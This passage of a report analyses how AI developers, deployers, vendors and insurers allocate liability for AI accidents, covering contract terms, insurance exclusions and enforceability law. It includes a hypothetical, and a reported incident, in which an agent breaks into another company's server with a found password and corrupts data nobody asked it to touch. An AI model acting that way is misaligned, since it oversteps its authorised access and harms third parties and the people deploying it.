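Because the clause omits the word "solely", OpenAI could also be responsible, and a court could then divide the damages between the two companies. The clause also contains no promise to repay OpenAI. A customer could read it as only preventing claims against OpenAI for what an agent does, while OpenAI could argue that the customer has accepted the final cost. The same section makes customers responsible for an agent's purchases, but Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that US law on electronic transactions lets buyers reverse some mistaken purchases regardless of the contract.

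Anthropic's Commercial Terms have no clause specifically about agents. They make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account", but the next sentence requires customers to report compromised accounts, so the clause may be mainly about security.

### An agent damages a stranger's systems

Suppose a retailer uses Claude to run an agent that compares prices online. A competitor's website blocks the agent, so the agent logs in to the competitor's server with a password it has found and corrupts the order records. Nobody at the retailer asked for this. A similar incident has already happened, though without a deployer. Dickinson Wright notes that OpenAI has acknowledged its own agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

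The competitor can sue both the retailer and Anthropic. Anthropic's copyright promise doesn't apply, but the retailer may have to reimburse Anthropic. Anthropic would probably argue that breaking into a server violates its Usage Policy, which aims to prevent real-world harm. The retailer would answer that the reimbursement clause covers a customer's use of the model that violates the policy, and that it used the model only to compare prices. That answer would be weaker if the retailer had ignored the policy's guidelines for agents.

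The retailer also promised to cover claims "related to" its inputs, and Anthropic could argue that the instruction to compare prices was an input. But almost everything a model does follows from some input, and if the promise reached that far, Anthropic would hardly have needed a separate promise about breaking its rules. Courts often interpret unclear wording against whoever wrote it, but these terms treat neither company as the drafter.

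Even if the retailer owes reimbursement, it does not have to cover any part of the claim that arises from Anthropic's own "violations of law". It is unclear whether that phrase covers negligence in training the model. An arbitrator in San Francisco would decide the question for an American customer. Arbitration is usually confidential, so other deployers might never learn the answer.

If the retailer does not owe reimbursement, it is unclear whether the cap limits contribution. The cap applies to "any damages arising out of or related to these Terms", even for negligence, but contribution is arguably a share of a debt to the victim rather than damages between the two companies.

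A lot of money depends on how these doubts are resolved. Suppose the competitor wins $100 million, the developer and deployer are jointly and severally liable, and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the deployer. Suppose also that the deployer and its insurer can together pay the full sum, and that the deployer paid the developer $2 million in fees over the past year. The deployer and its insurer would together bear the following cost, in millions of dollars.

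| Reading of the terms | Victim collects from developer | Victim collects from deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer must reimburse developer | 100 | 100 |
| No reimbursement, and the cap limits contribution | 2 | 98 |
| No reimbursement, and the cap does not limit contribution | 30 | 30 |

If the cap limits contribution, almost the whole cost stays with whichever company the victim chooses to collect from, regardless of fault. The cap could even help the deployer more than the developer. In the earlier $400 million accident, the developer could recover only $2 million from the deployer's side, instead of $110 million.

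Under OpenAI's terms, a retailer that built its own agent on an OpenAI model could argue that it was not using one of OpenAI's "agentic features". It could also argue that an agent that broke into a server was not acting on its behalf, if that phrase in the clause covers actions as well as shared content. But neither argument would help much if OpenAI's general agreement makes customers cover any claim arising from their use, as ConductAtlas reports.

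### A model's output injures someone

Suppose a clinic uses Claude to draft medication instructions, and a misplaced decimal point gives a patient ten times the proper dose. The patient sues the clinic and Anthropic. Anthropic owes the clinic no reimbursement, because the claim does not involve intellectual property. The clinic would also struggle to sue for breach of contract, since Anthropic promised nothing about accuracy and left the customer to decide when a person should review the output.

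Whether a customer such as a clinic must reimburse Anthropic depends on which rule it broke. The Commercial Terms require customers to evaluate output before using it, but breaking that rule does not trigger reimbursement. Breaking the Usage Policy does, and the policy has extra requirements for high-risk uses. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) mentions health as one of these high-risk areas, and Marks & Clerk report that the policy requires human oversight of decisions with a high impact on people's wellbeing.

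A clinic that let the instructions go out unchecked would therefore probably owe Anthropic the whole judgment, with no cap. If a doctor checked them and missed the error, the clinic would probably owe no reimbursement, unless Anthropic won the argument about inputs. It is less clear what the clinic would owe if the doctor had approved 200 drafts in an hour.

Reimbursement depends on the deployer's conduct, as economists would like, but only the deployer owes it. A careless clinic must reimburse Anthropic, but Anthropic does not promise to reimburse a careful clinic for a fault in the model. The 2026 update also adds controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions autonomously, so the operator of a warehouse robot that injured someone could face the same one-sided terms.

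OpenAI's terms on medical use are hard to reconcile. One section states that its services "are not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". But OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose terms allow its use in decisions about patients if professionals verify the information and do not rely mainly on it. A clinic that followed those terms could fairly claim to have used the product as OpenAI intended. That might reduce the clinic's share of the fault, but would not give it a right to reimbursement.

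### When a software vendor stands in between

Many businesses that use an AI model have no contract with its developer. They buy software from a vendor that has built it on the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI both permit. The vendor then has one contract with the developer and another with the business, and the promises in the two may not match.

Suppose a hospital pays a vendor $300,000 a year for Claude-based medication software, and their contract caps the total either can owe the other at one year's fees. A patient wins $10 million. If the patient collects from the hospital, the hospital can recover at most $300,000 from the vendor. The vendor cannot recover that amount from Anthropic under Anthropic's promise to cover copyright claims.

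If the hospital had skipped a review that the Usage Policy required, and the patient collected from Anthropic, the vendor would owe Anthropic the full $10 million, because its promise covers breaches by its own customers and has no cap. The vendor could recover only $300,000 from the hospital, so it would bear the other $9.7 million, although it neither trained the model nor skipped the review.

Some vendors try to pass the developer's terms on to their customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause, found in three software contracts, that binds the vendor's customer to the latest version of Anthropic's Commercial Terms. This may subject the hospital to Anthropic's rules without giving it the benefit of Anthropic's promises, because Anthropic has not signed the contract. Since Anthropic can usually change its terms on 30 days' notice, the hospital's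 duties could also change without anyone consulting it.

Other vendors disclaim all liability for the model. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes terms that exclude anything arising from a third-party provider, including the provider's output. PromptArmor also reads the terms of Splunk, a data-analysis company, as requiring customers to reimburse Splunk for claims that arise from misconfiguring its agents or failing to supervise them.

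Even Anthropic's copyright promise may not protect a hospital that uses Claude through a vendor's software. Anthropic makes the promise to its customer, here the vendor, and to the customer's "personnel, successors, and assigns", which don't include the hospital. If a publisher sued the hospital over text the model produced, the hospital would need a separate promise from the vendor. If the vendor paid under that promise, it might have trouble recovering the money from Anthropic, which covers judgments on infringement claims and might treat the hospital's demand as an ordinary contract debt. Anthropic could also argue that the claim arose from combining Claude with the vendor's software.

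Vendors defend their position by pointing out that they buy the model on standard terms they cannot negotiate. Cloud software companies once made a similar argument about outages, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk*. Some offered to pay customers only what they could recover from the cloud provider. Customers refused because the software company had chosen the provider, and the software companies eventually managed the risk with backup systems, insurance and higher prices. Mondaq's article argues that models pose a harder problem because they affect what the product does as well as whether it is available. If a developer retunes the model behind an agent that refunds customers, the agent may keep running but start refunding the wrong people.

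### Surveys and negotiated terms

The most systematic figures come from a March 2025 study by TermScout, a contract-data company, and CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology. State of AI reports that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33% offered intellectual property reimbursement, and 17% of contracts had a warranty that the product would match its documentation. Promises to cover copyright claims are therefore much less common among AI vendors generally than among the largest developers, and many vendors in the middle of a supply chain may offer their customers none.

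These figures need some caution because State of AI lists them without a sample size. The same table also gives Anthropic's cap as the greater of six months' fees or $100, while Anthropic's current Commercial Terms use 12 months.

Large customers can try to negotiate. Honigman advises them to exclude copyright reimbursement from the liability cap, require insurance that covers AI claims, and refuse blanket disclaimers about performance. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026), written for companies that sell agents, recommends a contract schedule that lists what an agent may do, which systems it may enter, and when a person must approve its actions.

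Most signed contracts are confidential, so such advice is much better evidence of what customers and vendors ask for than of what they get. A higher cap might also achieve little in health care, where a single injury can cost far more than the software. If the hospital above negotiated a cap of five times its annual fees, it could recover $1.5 million of the $10 million judgment and would still bear the other $8.5 million.

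### The developers' reasons and the deployers' objection

A developer that charges a customer $100,000 a year can afford little liability for large accidents. If the customer has even a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, the expected damages equal the entire fee. Honigman explains that vendors limit their liability partly because they cannot get adequate insurance for these risks. Developers can also argue that they do not control how customers use their models. OpenAI's clause on agents opens with a statement that the customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give them.

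The deployer, however, may be no better able to afford the $100 million. It also cannot inspect how the developer trained the model, so Honigman thinks deployers reasonably resist full responsibility for the harm the model causes. Vendors have likewise told their customers, according to Mondaq, that they cannot see the training data, test every possible result or predict when the developer will change the model. But victims often turn to the deployer first. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) describes a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares.

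Mondaq's article suggests a compromise in which the customer would have a remedy against the vendor if an agent went outside agreed limits, unless the customer's instructions or settings caused it. This resembles the earlier idea of dividing losses by cause. But the vendor would still have no matching promise from the developer, so it would pay for faults in a model it can neither inspect nor retrain.

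Customers who accept a liability cap may still try to avoid it after an accident. In a hypothetical from Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), an agent told to buy ten chairs buys a thousand, and the customer might allege gross negligence by the agent's provider to recover more than the cap. Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors about uncertainty over its contract protections, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

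## What insurance policies cover and exclude

Most insurance that might pay for an AI accident is in policies that do not mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that this "silent AI" cover accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. A deployer that has promised to reimburse a developer may therefore depend on a policy whose drafters never considered AI. Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI from such policies, while others sell separate cover for it.

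### Which existing policies might pay

Three kinds of liability policy matter most. General liability insurance covers injuries to people, damage to property, and wrongs such as defamation that insurers call personal and advertising injury. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers customers' losses when a technology product or service fails. Cyber insurance covers data breaches and attacks on computer systems.

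These policies can cover AI silently because they mostly describe a kind of harm without specifying its cause. If a forklift injures a visitor to a warehouse, a general liability policy normally covers the claim whether a person or an AI model was steering, unless one of its exclusions applies.

An AI accident can go uncovered even when a business holds more than one liability policy. For example, a clinic's patient might receive ten times the proper dose because a model misplaced a decimal point. The clinic's general liability policy covers bodily injury but may exclude professional services. Its professional liability insurer might also refuse to pay, arguing that relying on AI output is not an exercise of professional judgement. An article in the National Law Review, a legal news site, predicts that insurers will try this argument.

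The retailer whose agent broke into a competitor's server would have a harder time getting an insurer to pay. The agent corrupted order records, and ISO's standard general liability form does not count electronic data as tangible property. Cyber policies mainly cover attacks on the policyholder, but here the retailer's own agent was the attacker. Technology errors and omissions cover might fit better, but a retailer that sells no technology may not have bought any.

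Insurers may also argue that the harm was not an accident because the company deployed the AI system on purpose, according to another National Law Review article. This argument seems weak in general, since people also drive cars on purpose and insurers still pay for crashes. It would be stronger if the company had kept using a system after learning that it caused such harm.

### The standard exclusions of 2026

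After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, insurers found that policies that didn't mention cyberattacks could still cover the damage. The insurance marketplace Lloyd's of London then required property insurers to state whether they covered cyber losses. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who recount this history in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, see the same split emerging over AI, with some insurers explicitly covering AI losses and others excluding them.

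Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three standard AI exclusions to their general liability policies. The forms come from ISO, which belongs to the data company Verisk. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes Verisk's summary of them.

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
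| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed operations |

CG 40 47 is the broadest exclusion. An insurer that chose CG 40 48 instead would stop covering a chatbot's defamatory statements but would still cover a patient's injury. CG 35 08 applies to the separate part of the policy that covers harm from products a company has sold or work it has finished, so it matters most to manufacturers and contractors.

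Each form has its own definition of generative AI, but the term usually means systems that produce text, images, code or other content, which includes frontier models. An agent built on a frontier model also acts by producing text or code, so an insurer could argue that the exclusion applies to what the agent does as well as what it writes. The exclusion would be harder to apply to a warehouse robot that only recognises obstacles. Hindustan Times reports that Verisk is considering further exclusions for other AI risks, including agents. This suggests that the present forms may not settle every such case.

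The wording on causation may matter more than the definition. CG 40 47 excludes harm "arising out of, or attributable to" generative AI, and the National Law Review explains that AI need not be the only cause under such wording. Suppose a doctor at the clinic had read the faulty instructions and approved them. The patient could fairly blame the doctor, but the injury would still have arisen partly out of the model's output, so the insurer could refuse to pay.

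Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* says that AI exclusions limited to claims "for" a particular loss are narrower than those with broad causal wording. It warns that broad causal wording, combined with a loose definition that adds "similar automated decision-making systems", for example, can exclude losses that have little to do with AI. If a company's route-planning software sent a lorry down an icy road and it crashed, the company might have to argue over whether the software triggered the exclusion, even though the crash was an ordinary one.

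The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. Insurance Journal reports that it removes cover for claims over the use or development of AI, and even for claims that the policyholder failed to recognise someone else's AI-generated content. A company that has never bought an AI product could therefore lose cover for a claim that it relied on an AI-forged document.

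No leading court decision has yet interpreted these exclusions, according to Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal. Policyholders will probably argue that courts should read unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them. This argument will work better where it is unclear whether the definition applies than in a case like the clinic's, where a generative model wrote the wrong dose.

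### How many policies contain them

Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law, which cites an unnamed review of state filings. Insurers file forms with state regulators so that they can use them later. The figure therefore doesn't show how many policies exclude generative AI, because an insurer might add a filed exclusion to thousands of policies or to none.

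The filings, which average about 48 per state, also may not have come from thousands of insurers. If the review counted every form, company and state separately, one insurance group with five subsidiaries could account for 735 filings by submitting all three ISO forms in all 49 states.

Insurers can file AI exclusions automatically. AIG and Chubb can both use the Verisk exclusions, and an AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company routinely adopts ISO's standard forms. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of AI exclusions so far as limited and says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions for cyber incidents, professional services or contractual liability.

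McMullin nevertheless expects insurers to adopt some form of AI exclusion quickly in most kinds of cover. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, argues that without exclusions an underwriter might refuse to insure a business at all. But Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to leave insurers that did so. The threat is believable because Marsh earns its money from buyers of insurance. However, clients can leave only if other insurers still offer the cover.

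### Policies written for AI losses

Policies that name AI losses differ mainly in their triggers, the events that oblige the insurer to pay. The oldest product in the survey by Leung and colleagues is aiSure, which the reinsurer Munich Re has offered since 2018. Under aiSure, a business guarantees its customers that a model will perform to an agreed standard, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Falling short of that standard triggers payment, so customers need not prove negligence, but the guarantee does not extend to third parties whom the model injures.

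Armilla, which specializes in AI insurance, sells liability cover whose triggers include model errors and agent failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers an agent's false statements, copyright infringement and data leaks, and ties its cover to an audit. Apollo, an insurer at Lloyd's, focuses on autonomous systems. The cyber insurer Coalition covers the cost of responding to deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images of real people. But a company that sent money to a fraudster after a fake video call might need a crime policy to recover the money.

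AI insurance policies have modest limits. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal. Leung and colleagues list limits of $50 million for AIUC and $25 million for Armilla, which raised its limit in January 2026. A $50 million policy would pay for one-eighth of the $400 million accident in the earlier example. Large companies often combine policies from several insurers, but each insurer has to be willing to take on the same risk.

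Policy conditions may also suit frontier AI poorly. Some policies cover only a model that the policyholder has declared, and only for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. A deployer might face a dispute if the developer replaced the model behind the deployer's product during the policy year. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Read literally, this exclusion could apply to nearly every frontier model, since even their developers cannot fully explain them.

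Existing policies may cover AI losses only up to a sublimit, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss. A business with a $20 million cyber policy and a $1 million AI sublimit has $1 million of cover for an AI accident, though it may well think it has more.

### Fifty-five threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues made the broadest survey of this market, as it stood in May 2026. They listed 55 threats from AI, drawing on catalogues that security researchers use, and compared each with 26 insurance items. Fourteen were AI insurance products or additions to policies, six were existing kinds of insurance, and six were exclusions or groups of exclusions.

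This gave 1,430 combinations. For each, three people independently decided whether insurers' public materials showed cover, silence, an exclusion or no position, and settled disagreements by discussion. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, but made the final decisions themselves.

| Position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
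| Covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

The most commonly covered risks were copyright infringement and attacks that trick a model into misclassifying something, with nine products covering each. Eight products covered hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods. None covered "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by employees without their employer's approval. A deployer with cover for the system it bought may therefore have none for tools its staff signed up to on their own.

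To calculate the 52.7% figure, Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, regardless of what the policy itself provided. The figure is therefore not the chance that an insurer would pay. The researchers call it an upper limit and expect that a study of actual policies would find much less cover.

The count also gives every product equal weight. CG 40 47 and its two companion forms count as one of the 26 items, although any American insurer that uses ISO forms can adopt them. Leung and colleagues recorded those forms as excluding three of the 55 threats because they counted only what the public wording directly captures. They acknowledge that the phrase "arising out of" could exclude many more. If it excluded all 55, the number of exclusions in the table would rise from 91 to 143.

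The 55 threats also differ in how much danger they pose. Some overlap, and some rarely happen. A companion study compared them with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gradually performs worse as the world becomes less like its training data, but none of the incidents involved it. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be undercounted, however, because the study used public incidents and companies have little reason to announce that a model is slowly getting worse.

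The survey found no product that covered the combined losses many policyholders would suffer if one widely used model failed.

### When one model fails for many customers

Insurers can promise far more than they hold because they do not expect every policyholder to claim at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 deployers $50 million of cover each, and each deployer has a 1% chance a year of an accident that uses up the whole limit. The insurer expects ten such accidents a year, costing $500 million. If the accidents are independent, $1 billion would pay all claims in more than 99% of years.

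Now suppose that all 1,000 deployers use the same model and the only danger is a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects them all. The insurer's expected claims are still $500 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $50 billion in the other.

This makes the cover expensive even though the average loss has not changed. Suppose investors want an extra 5% a year for putting their money at risk. In the independent case, the insurer needs $1 billion from them, which adds $50,000 to each premium on top of $500,000 for expected claims. In the shared case, it needs $50 billion, which adds $2.5 million. The premium rises from $550,000 to $3 million, and few deployers would pay six times their expected loss for insurance.

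Hurricanes also produce many claims at once, but insurers can map the coast, study a century of storms and limit how many houses they cover in one place. A faulty model has no location and no agreed scale of severity, and insurers have little history to price it from. Leung and colleagues conclude that private insurers cannot handle this risk with ordinary policies. The largest accidents are therefore mostly uncovered, because even where no exclusion applies, losses exceed the policy limits.

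They expect insurers to respond by capping their total payments for one model's failure, or by excluding failures at an AI provider. Deployers would then lose their cover in the accidents for which the developer was most to blame. Insurers could continue to cover isolated mistakes, such as one company supervising its agent badly.

When an AI system repeats an error, the payout under a single policy can also depend on how the policy counts events. Suppose a system gives 1,000 patients the same bad advice, each patient loses $40,000, and the policy has a retention of $50,000 per event. If the policy treats this as one event, the insurer owes $39.95 million, subject to the limit. If it treats each patient as a separate event, every loss is below the retention and the insurer owes nothing.

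Reimbursement clauses determine who pays for a shared fault, but they do not solve the underlying problem. If the developer in the example had promised to reimburse all 1,000 deployers, it alone would owe the $50 billion. If the deployers bore their own losses, up to 1,000 separate policies might contribute. This is an argument for leaving some of the cost with deployers, who together may be able to buy far more insurance than one developer can. The argument fails if their insurers exclude the developer's faults, or if a few insurers wrote most of the policies and cannot pay all the claims.

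### What cover the developers have

Anthropic has told investors that it may not be able to insure itself against a catastrophe. The warning appears in its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the prospectus as warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover such a risk. Anthropic added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

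Companies have good reason to list every danger in a prospectus, because investors may sue over one it left out. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in these filings. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence of a shortage of insurance, which people who sell insurance also describe. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover, which he said does not exist.

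The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). This is consistent with Anthropic's published terms, which exempt reimbursement from the liability cap. Anthropic has therefore promised reimbursement without a limit, although its insurance, like all insurance, has one. Most of what it has promised customers concerns intellectual property, so after a physical accident Anthropic would be more likely to face a victim's lawsuit than a customer's claim for reimbursement.

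Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors over books it had used to train its models, and Sellers reports that insurance did not fully cover the settlement. Anthropic paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. These figures don't show how much insurers covered, so the uninsured share could be anything from a small retention to nearly the whole amount.

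OpenAI had bought about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Financial Times report and relayed by The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI has grown a great deal since then and may have bought more. Even if all of that $300 million applied, the $400 million accident would exceed it by about $100 million.

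According to the same report, OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which means setting money aside for its own losses instead of paying an insurer to bear them. OpenAI had raised roughly $60 billion from investors. A company can also set up its own insurer, called a captive, but the company still bears the loss unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers.

Anthropic could afford to self-insure against quite large accidents. It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to prospectus passages quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. The $400 million accident would take about 0.3% of that total, and a $50 billion accident about 38%. But Anthropic has also committed around $450 billion to cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. Victims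 of a very large accident might have to compete with its suppliers for its remaining money.

A developer that insures itself still has reason to prevent accidents, but it doesn't get an outside opinion of its risk. Insurers often test a model by simulation before they cover it, which gives investors and regulators some independent evidence about the risk. Hindustan Times reports that the major AI companies buy specialist policies worth far less than they could lose. They may do so to get this independent evidence.

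Estimates of what AI companies could lose vary enormously. Insurers that specialise in AI put the largest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the same article. High estimates help these insurers sell coverage, and nobody has the claims history to check them. Still, the $1.5 billion settlement alone was 30 times the $50 million that Munich Re offers on one policy.

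### Whether the policy backs the contract

ISO's standard general liability form excludes liability that the policyholder takes on by contract, such as a promise to reimburse another company, with two exceptions. It covers damages the policyholder would have owed without the contract. It also covers another party's tort liability for bodily injury or property damage if the policyholder agreed to take on that liability before the harm occurred.

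The second exception could help the software vendor in the earlier hospital example. The vendor owed Anthropic $10 million because the hospital had skipped a required review and a patient was hurt. The vendor had taken on Anthropic's liability for a bodily injury, so its general liability insurer might have to pay, unless an exclusion for professional services or AI applied.

The retailer whose agent corrupted order records would probably not be covered under the same exception, because ISO's form does not count data loss as property damage. The exception also does not apply to a promise to cover copyright claims. Companies that make such promises need errors and omissions, cyber or media cover, but Bloomberg Law warns that several kinds of policy have their own exclusions for contractual liability. Munich Re's aiSure is unusual because it insures a contractual promise.

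Requiring a deployer to add the developer as an additional insured does not avoid these problems if the policy contains CG 40 47, because the exclusion applies to both companies. The developer would then be insured under a policy that covers accidents such as falls on the deployer's premises, but not harm caused by the AI.

The deployer in the earlier example has $60 million in assets and a policy that pays up to $50 million above a $5 million retention. It has promised to reimburse the developer in full, and an accident costs $100 million. If the policy covers both AI accidents and reimbursement promises, the deployer and its insurer pay $50 million each and the developer pays nothing. If the policy excludes AI, the deployer pays the $60 million it has and the developer's side bears the other $40 million.

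Adding the developer as an additional insured would change neither result. If the policy covered the accident, the two companies would share the same $50 million limit. The AI exclusion would bar claims by both, leaving the developer with no claim on the deployer's insurer and $40 million of the reimbursement the deployer promised unpaid.

A contract that only requires the deployer to hold general liability insurance can leave AI losses uninsured, because a policy with an AI exclusion still meets that requirement. The developer would need to require cover for AI losses specifically and read the policy's endorsements. It would also need to check them again each year, since the insurer could add an exclusion at renewal even though the reimbursement clause had not changed.

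## Which clauses the law will enforce

Courts in the United States and England generally let businesses decide who will pay for an accident. If a deployer has promised to cover every claim against a developer, a court will usually enforce the promise, even if the deployer made a bad bargain. The traditional exceptions depend mostly on how clearly the companies wrote the promise and how badly the reimbursed company behaved. Colorado and the European Union have recently added rules that apply to AI, and two bills in the U.S. Congress would go further.

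### Promises to cover another company's negligence

A company can promise to pay for accidents caused by someone else's negligence, but judges want to be sure that it meant to. If the contract only mentions "all claims", they may conclude that it doesn't cover claims caused by the reimbursed company's own negligence.

Texas is especially strict. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Daniel Construction Company* (1987), its Supreme Court held that a reimbursement clause must state specifically that it covers the reimbursed party's own negligence. The court later added that the wording must be conspicuous, for example in capitals or contrasting type. New York is less strict. Its highest court held in *Levine v. Shell Oil Company* (1971) that a broad promise to cover all claims could include Shell's own negligence without using the word "negligence".

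California courts may enforce a general promise to reimburse a company that merely failed to notice a danger, but they usually require clearer wording if the company helped create the danger. A developer that trained a faulty model would probably need the clearer wording, because it did more than overlook a fault.

English courts traditionally used a test from *Canada Steamship Lines v. The King* (1952) to decide whether a clause that does not mention negligence still covers it. The court asked whether the words were wide enough to include negligence, and then whether the parties could have had some other kind of liability in mind. Judges now treat the test as guidance, and they are less suspicious of clauses that two well-advised businesses have negotiated.

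These differences could decide who pays under AI developers' standard terms. A customer's promise to cover any claim arising from its use of a model might include claims caused by the developer's negligence under New York law but not under Texas law. Developers usually write these contracts, which usually specify which law applies.

### Gross negligence, deliberate harm and punitive damages

Gross negligence is carelessness so extreme that it approaches recklessness. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corporation* (1992), New York's highest court held that a fire alarm company could not rely on a liability cap if it had been grossly negligent. But in *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corporation* (1985), the same court had held that public policy bars enforcement of a reimbursement promise only for injuries caused intentionally.

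A grossly negligent developer in New York could therefore lose the protection of its cap and still make the deployer reimburse it. The court treated the two differently because a reimbursement promise changes who pays the victim without reducing what the victim can recover, whereas a cap leaves the injured company with less. This distinction reflects the court's concern for victims but does little for safety, because a developer that expects reimbursement has less reason to avoid even gross negligence.

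Other courts have taken different views on whether a clause can cover gross negligence, and a US federal court had to decide the question under maritime law after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. English law has no general rule against covering gross negligence, so the outcome there depends mainly on the words of the contract. But English courts will not let a company escape liability for its own fraud.

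California's Civil Code prohibits contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that the prohibition also applies to clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. A separate section voids a promise to reimburse someone for a future act that they know is unlawful when they commit it. A developer that knowingly broke a safety statute could therefore have trouble passing the cost to deployers, and each new AI safety statute gives deployers another possible ground for refusing to pay.

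Punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, lose their purpose if someone else pays them. California and New York do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, while many other states do. If $100 million of a $400 million judgment against a developer were punitive, a deployer in California could argue that its reimbursement promise covered at most the other $300 million. English courts rarely award punitive damages, and the Court of Appeal has allowed an employer to insure against the ones it owed for its employees' conduct.

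### Standard terms that customers cannot negotiate

An American court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract term, which usually means that both the term and the process of agreeing to it were unfair. Businesses seldom win this argument, because courts expect them to read contracts and protect their own interests. One exception was *A & M Produce Company v. FMC Corporation* (1982), in which a California court refused to enforce small-print terms against a farming company that had bought an unsuitable tomato-processing machine from FMC. The terms disclaimed the seller's warranties and barred the buyer from recovering lost profits. FMC had far more bargaining power than the farming company and knew far more about the machine. A developer that sells a frontier model to a clinic has the same advantages over the clinic.

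English law gives business customers more protection under the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*. A company cannot exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can limit its liability for other negligent damage, or for breaking its own standard terms, only if the limit is reasonable. If the limit is a fixed sum, the court must consider what resources the company could expect to have and how much insurance it could have bought. A rich developer would struggle to defend a tiny cap given its resources, but it could argue that nobody sells enough insurance for a catastrophe.

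The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 does not restrict every clause that shifts liability between businesses. Two Court of Appeal cases reported in 1987 concerned the same standard term, which made a business that hired an excavator and its driver responsible for the driver's negligence. In *Phillips Products v. Hyland*, the driver damaged the hirer's own factory, and the court refused to enforce the term because it was unreasonable. In *Thompson v. T. Lohan (Plant Hire)*, a driver's negligence killed a man at a quarry. The court enforced the term because the man's widow could still recover in full and the term only decided which company would pay. On that reasoning, a court would apply the Act's reasonableness test to a developer's refusal to pay for damage to the deployer's own systems, but not to the deployer's promise to cover the developer's liability for a stranger's injury.

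The Act's reasonableness test also doesn't apply if English law governs the contract only because the companies chose it, so two American companies could not get this protection just by choosing English law.

Courts have little experience of applying these rules to AI agents. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by the payments news site PYMNTS, expects courts to examine a company's attempts to disclaim responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled. Since January 2026, according to PYMNTS, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI itself caused the harm. The developer and deployer can still each argue that the other was responsible.

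### Colorado's ban in discrimination cases

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) goes further than the general law by voiding some promises between AI developers and deployers, however clearly the companies wrote them. The governor signed the bill on 14 May, and the ban applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The law applies when someone sues for unlawful discrimination under state law over a "consequential decision" that an automated system materially influenced. These decisions concern education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. The court must divide fault between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation". The law does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits.

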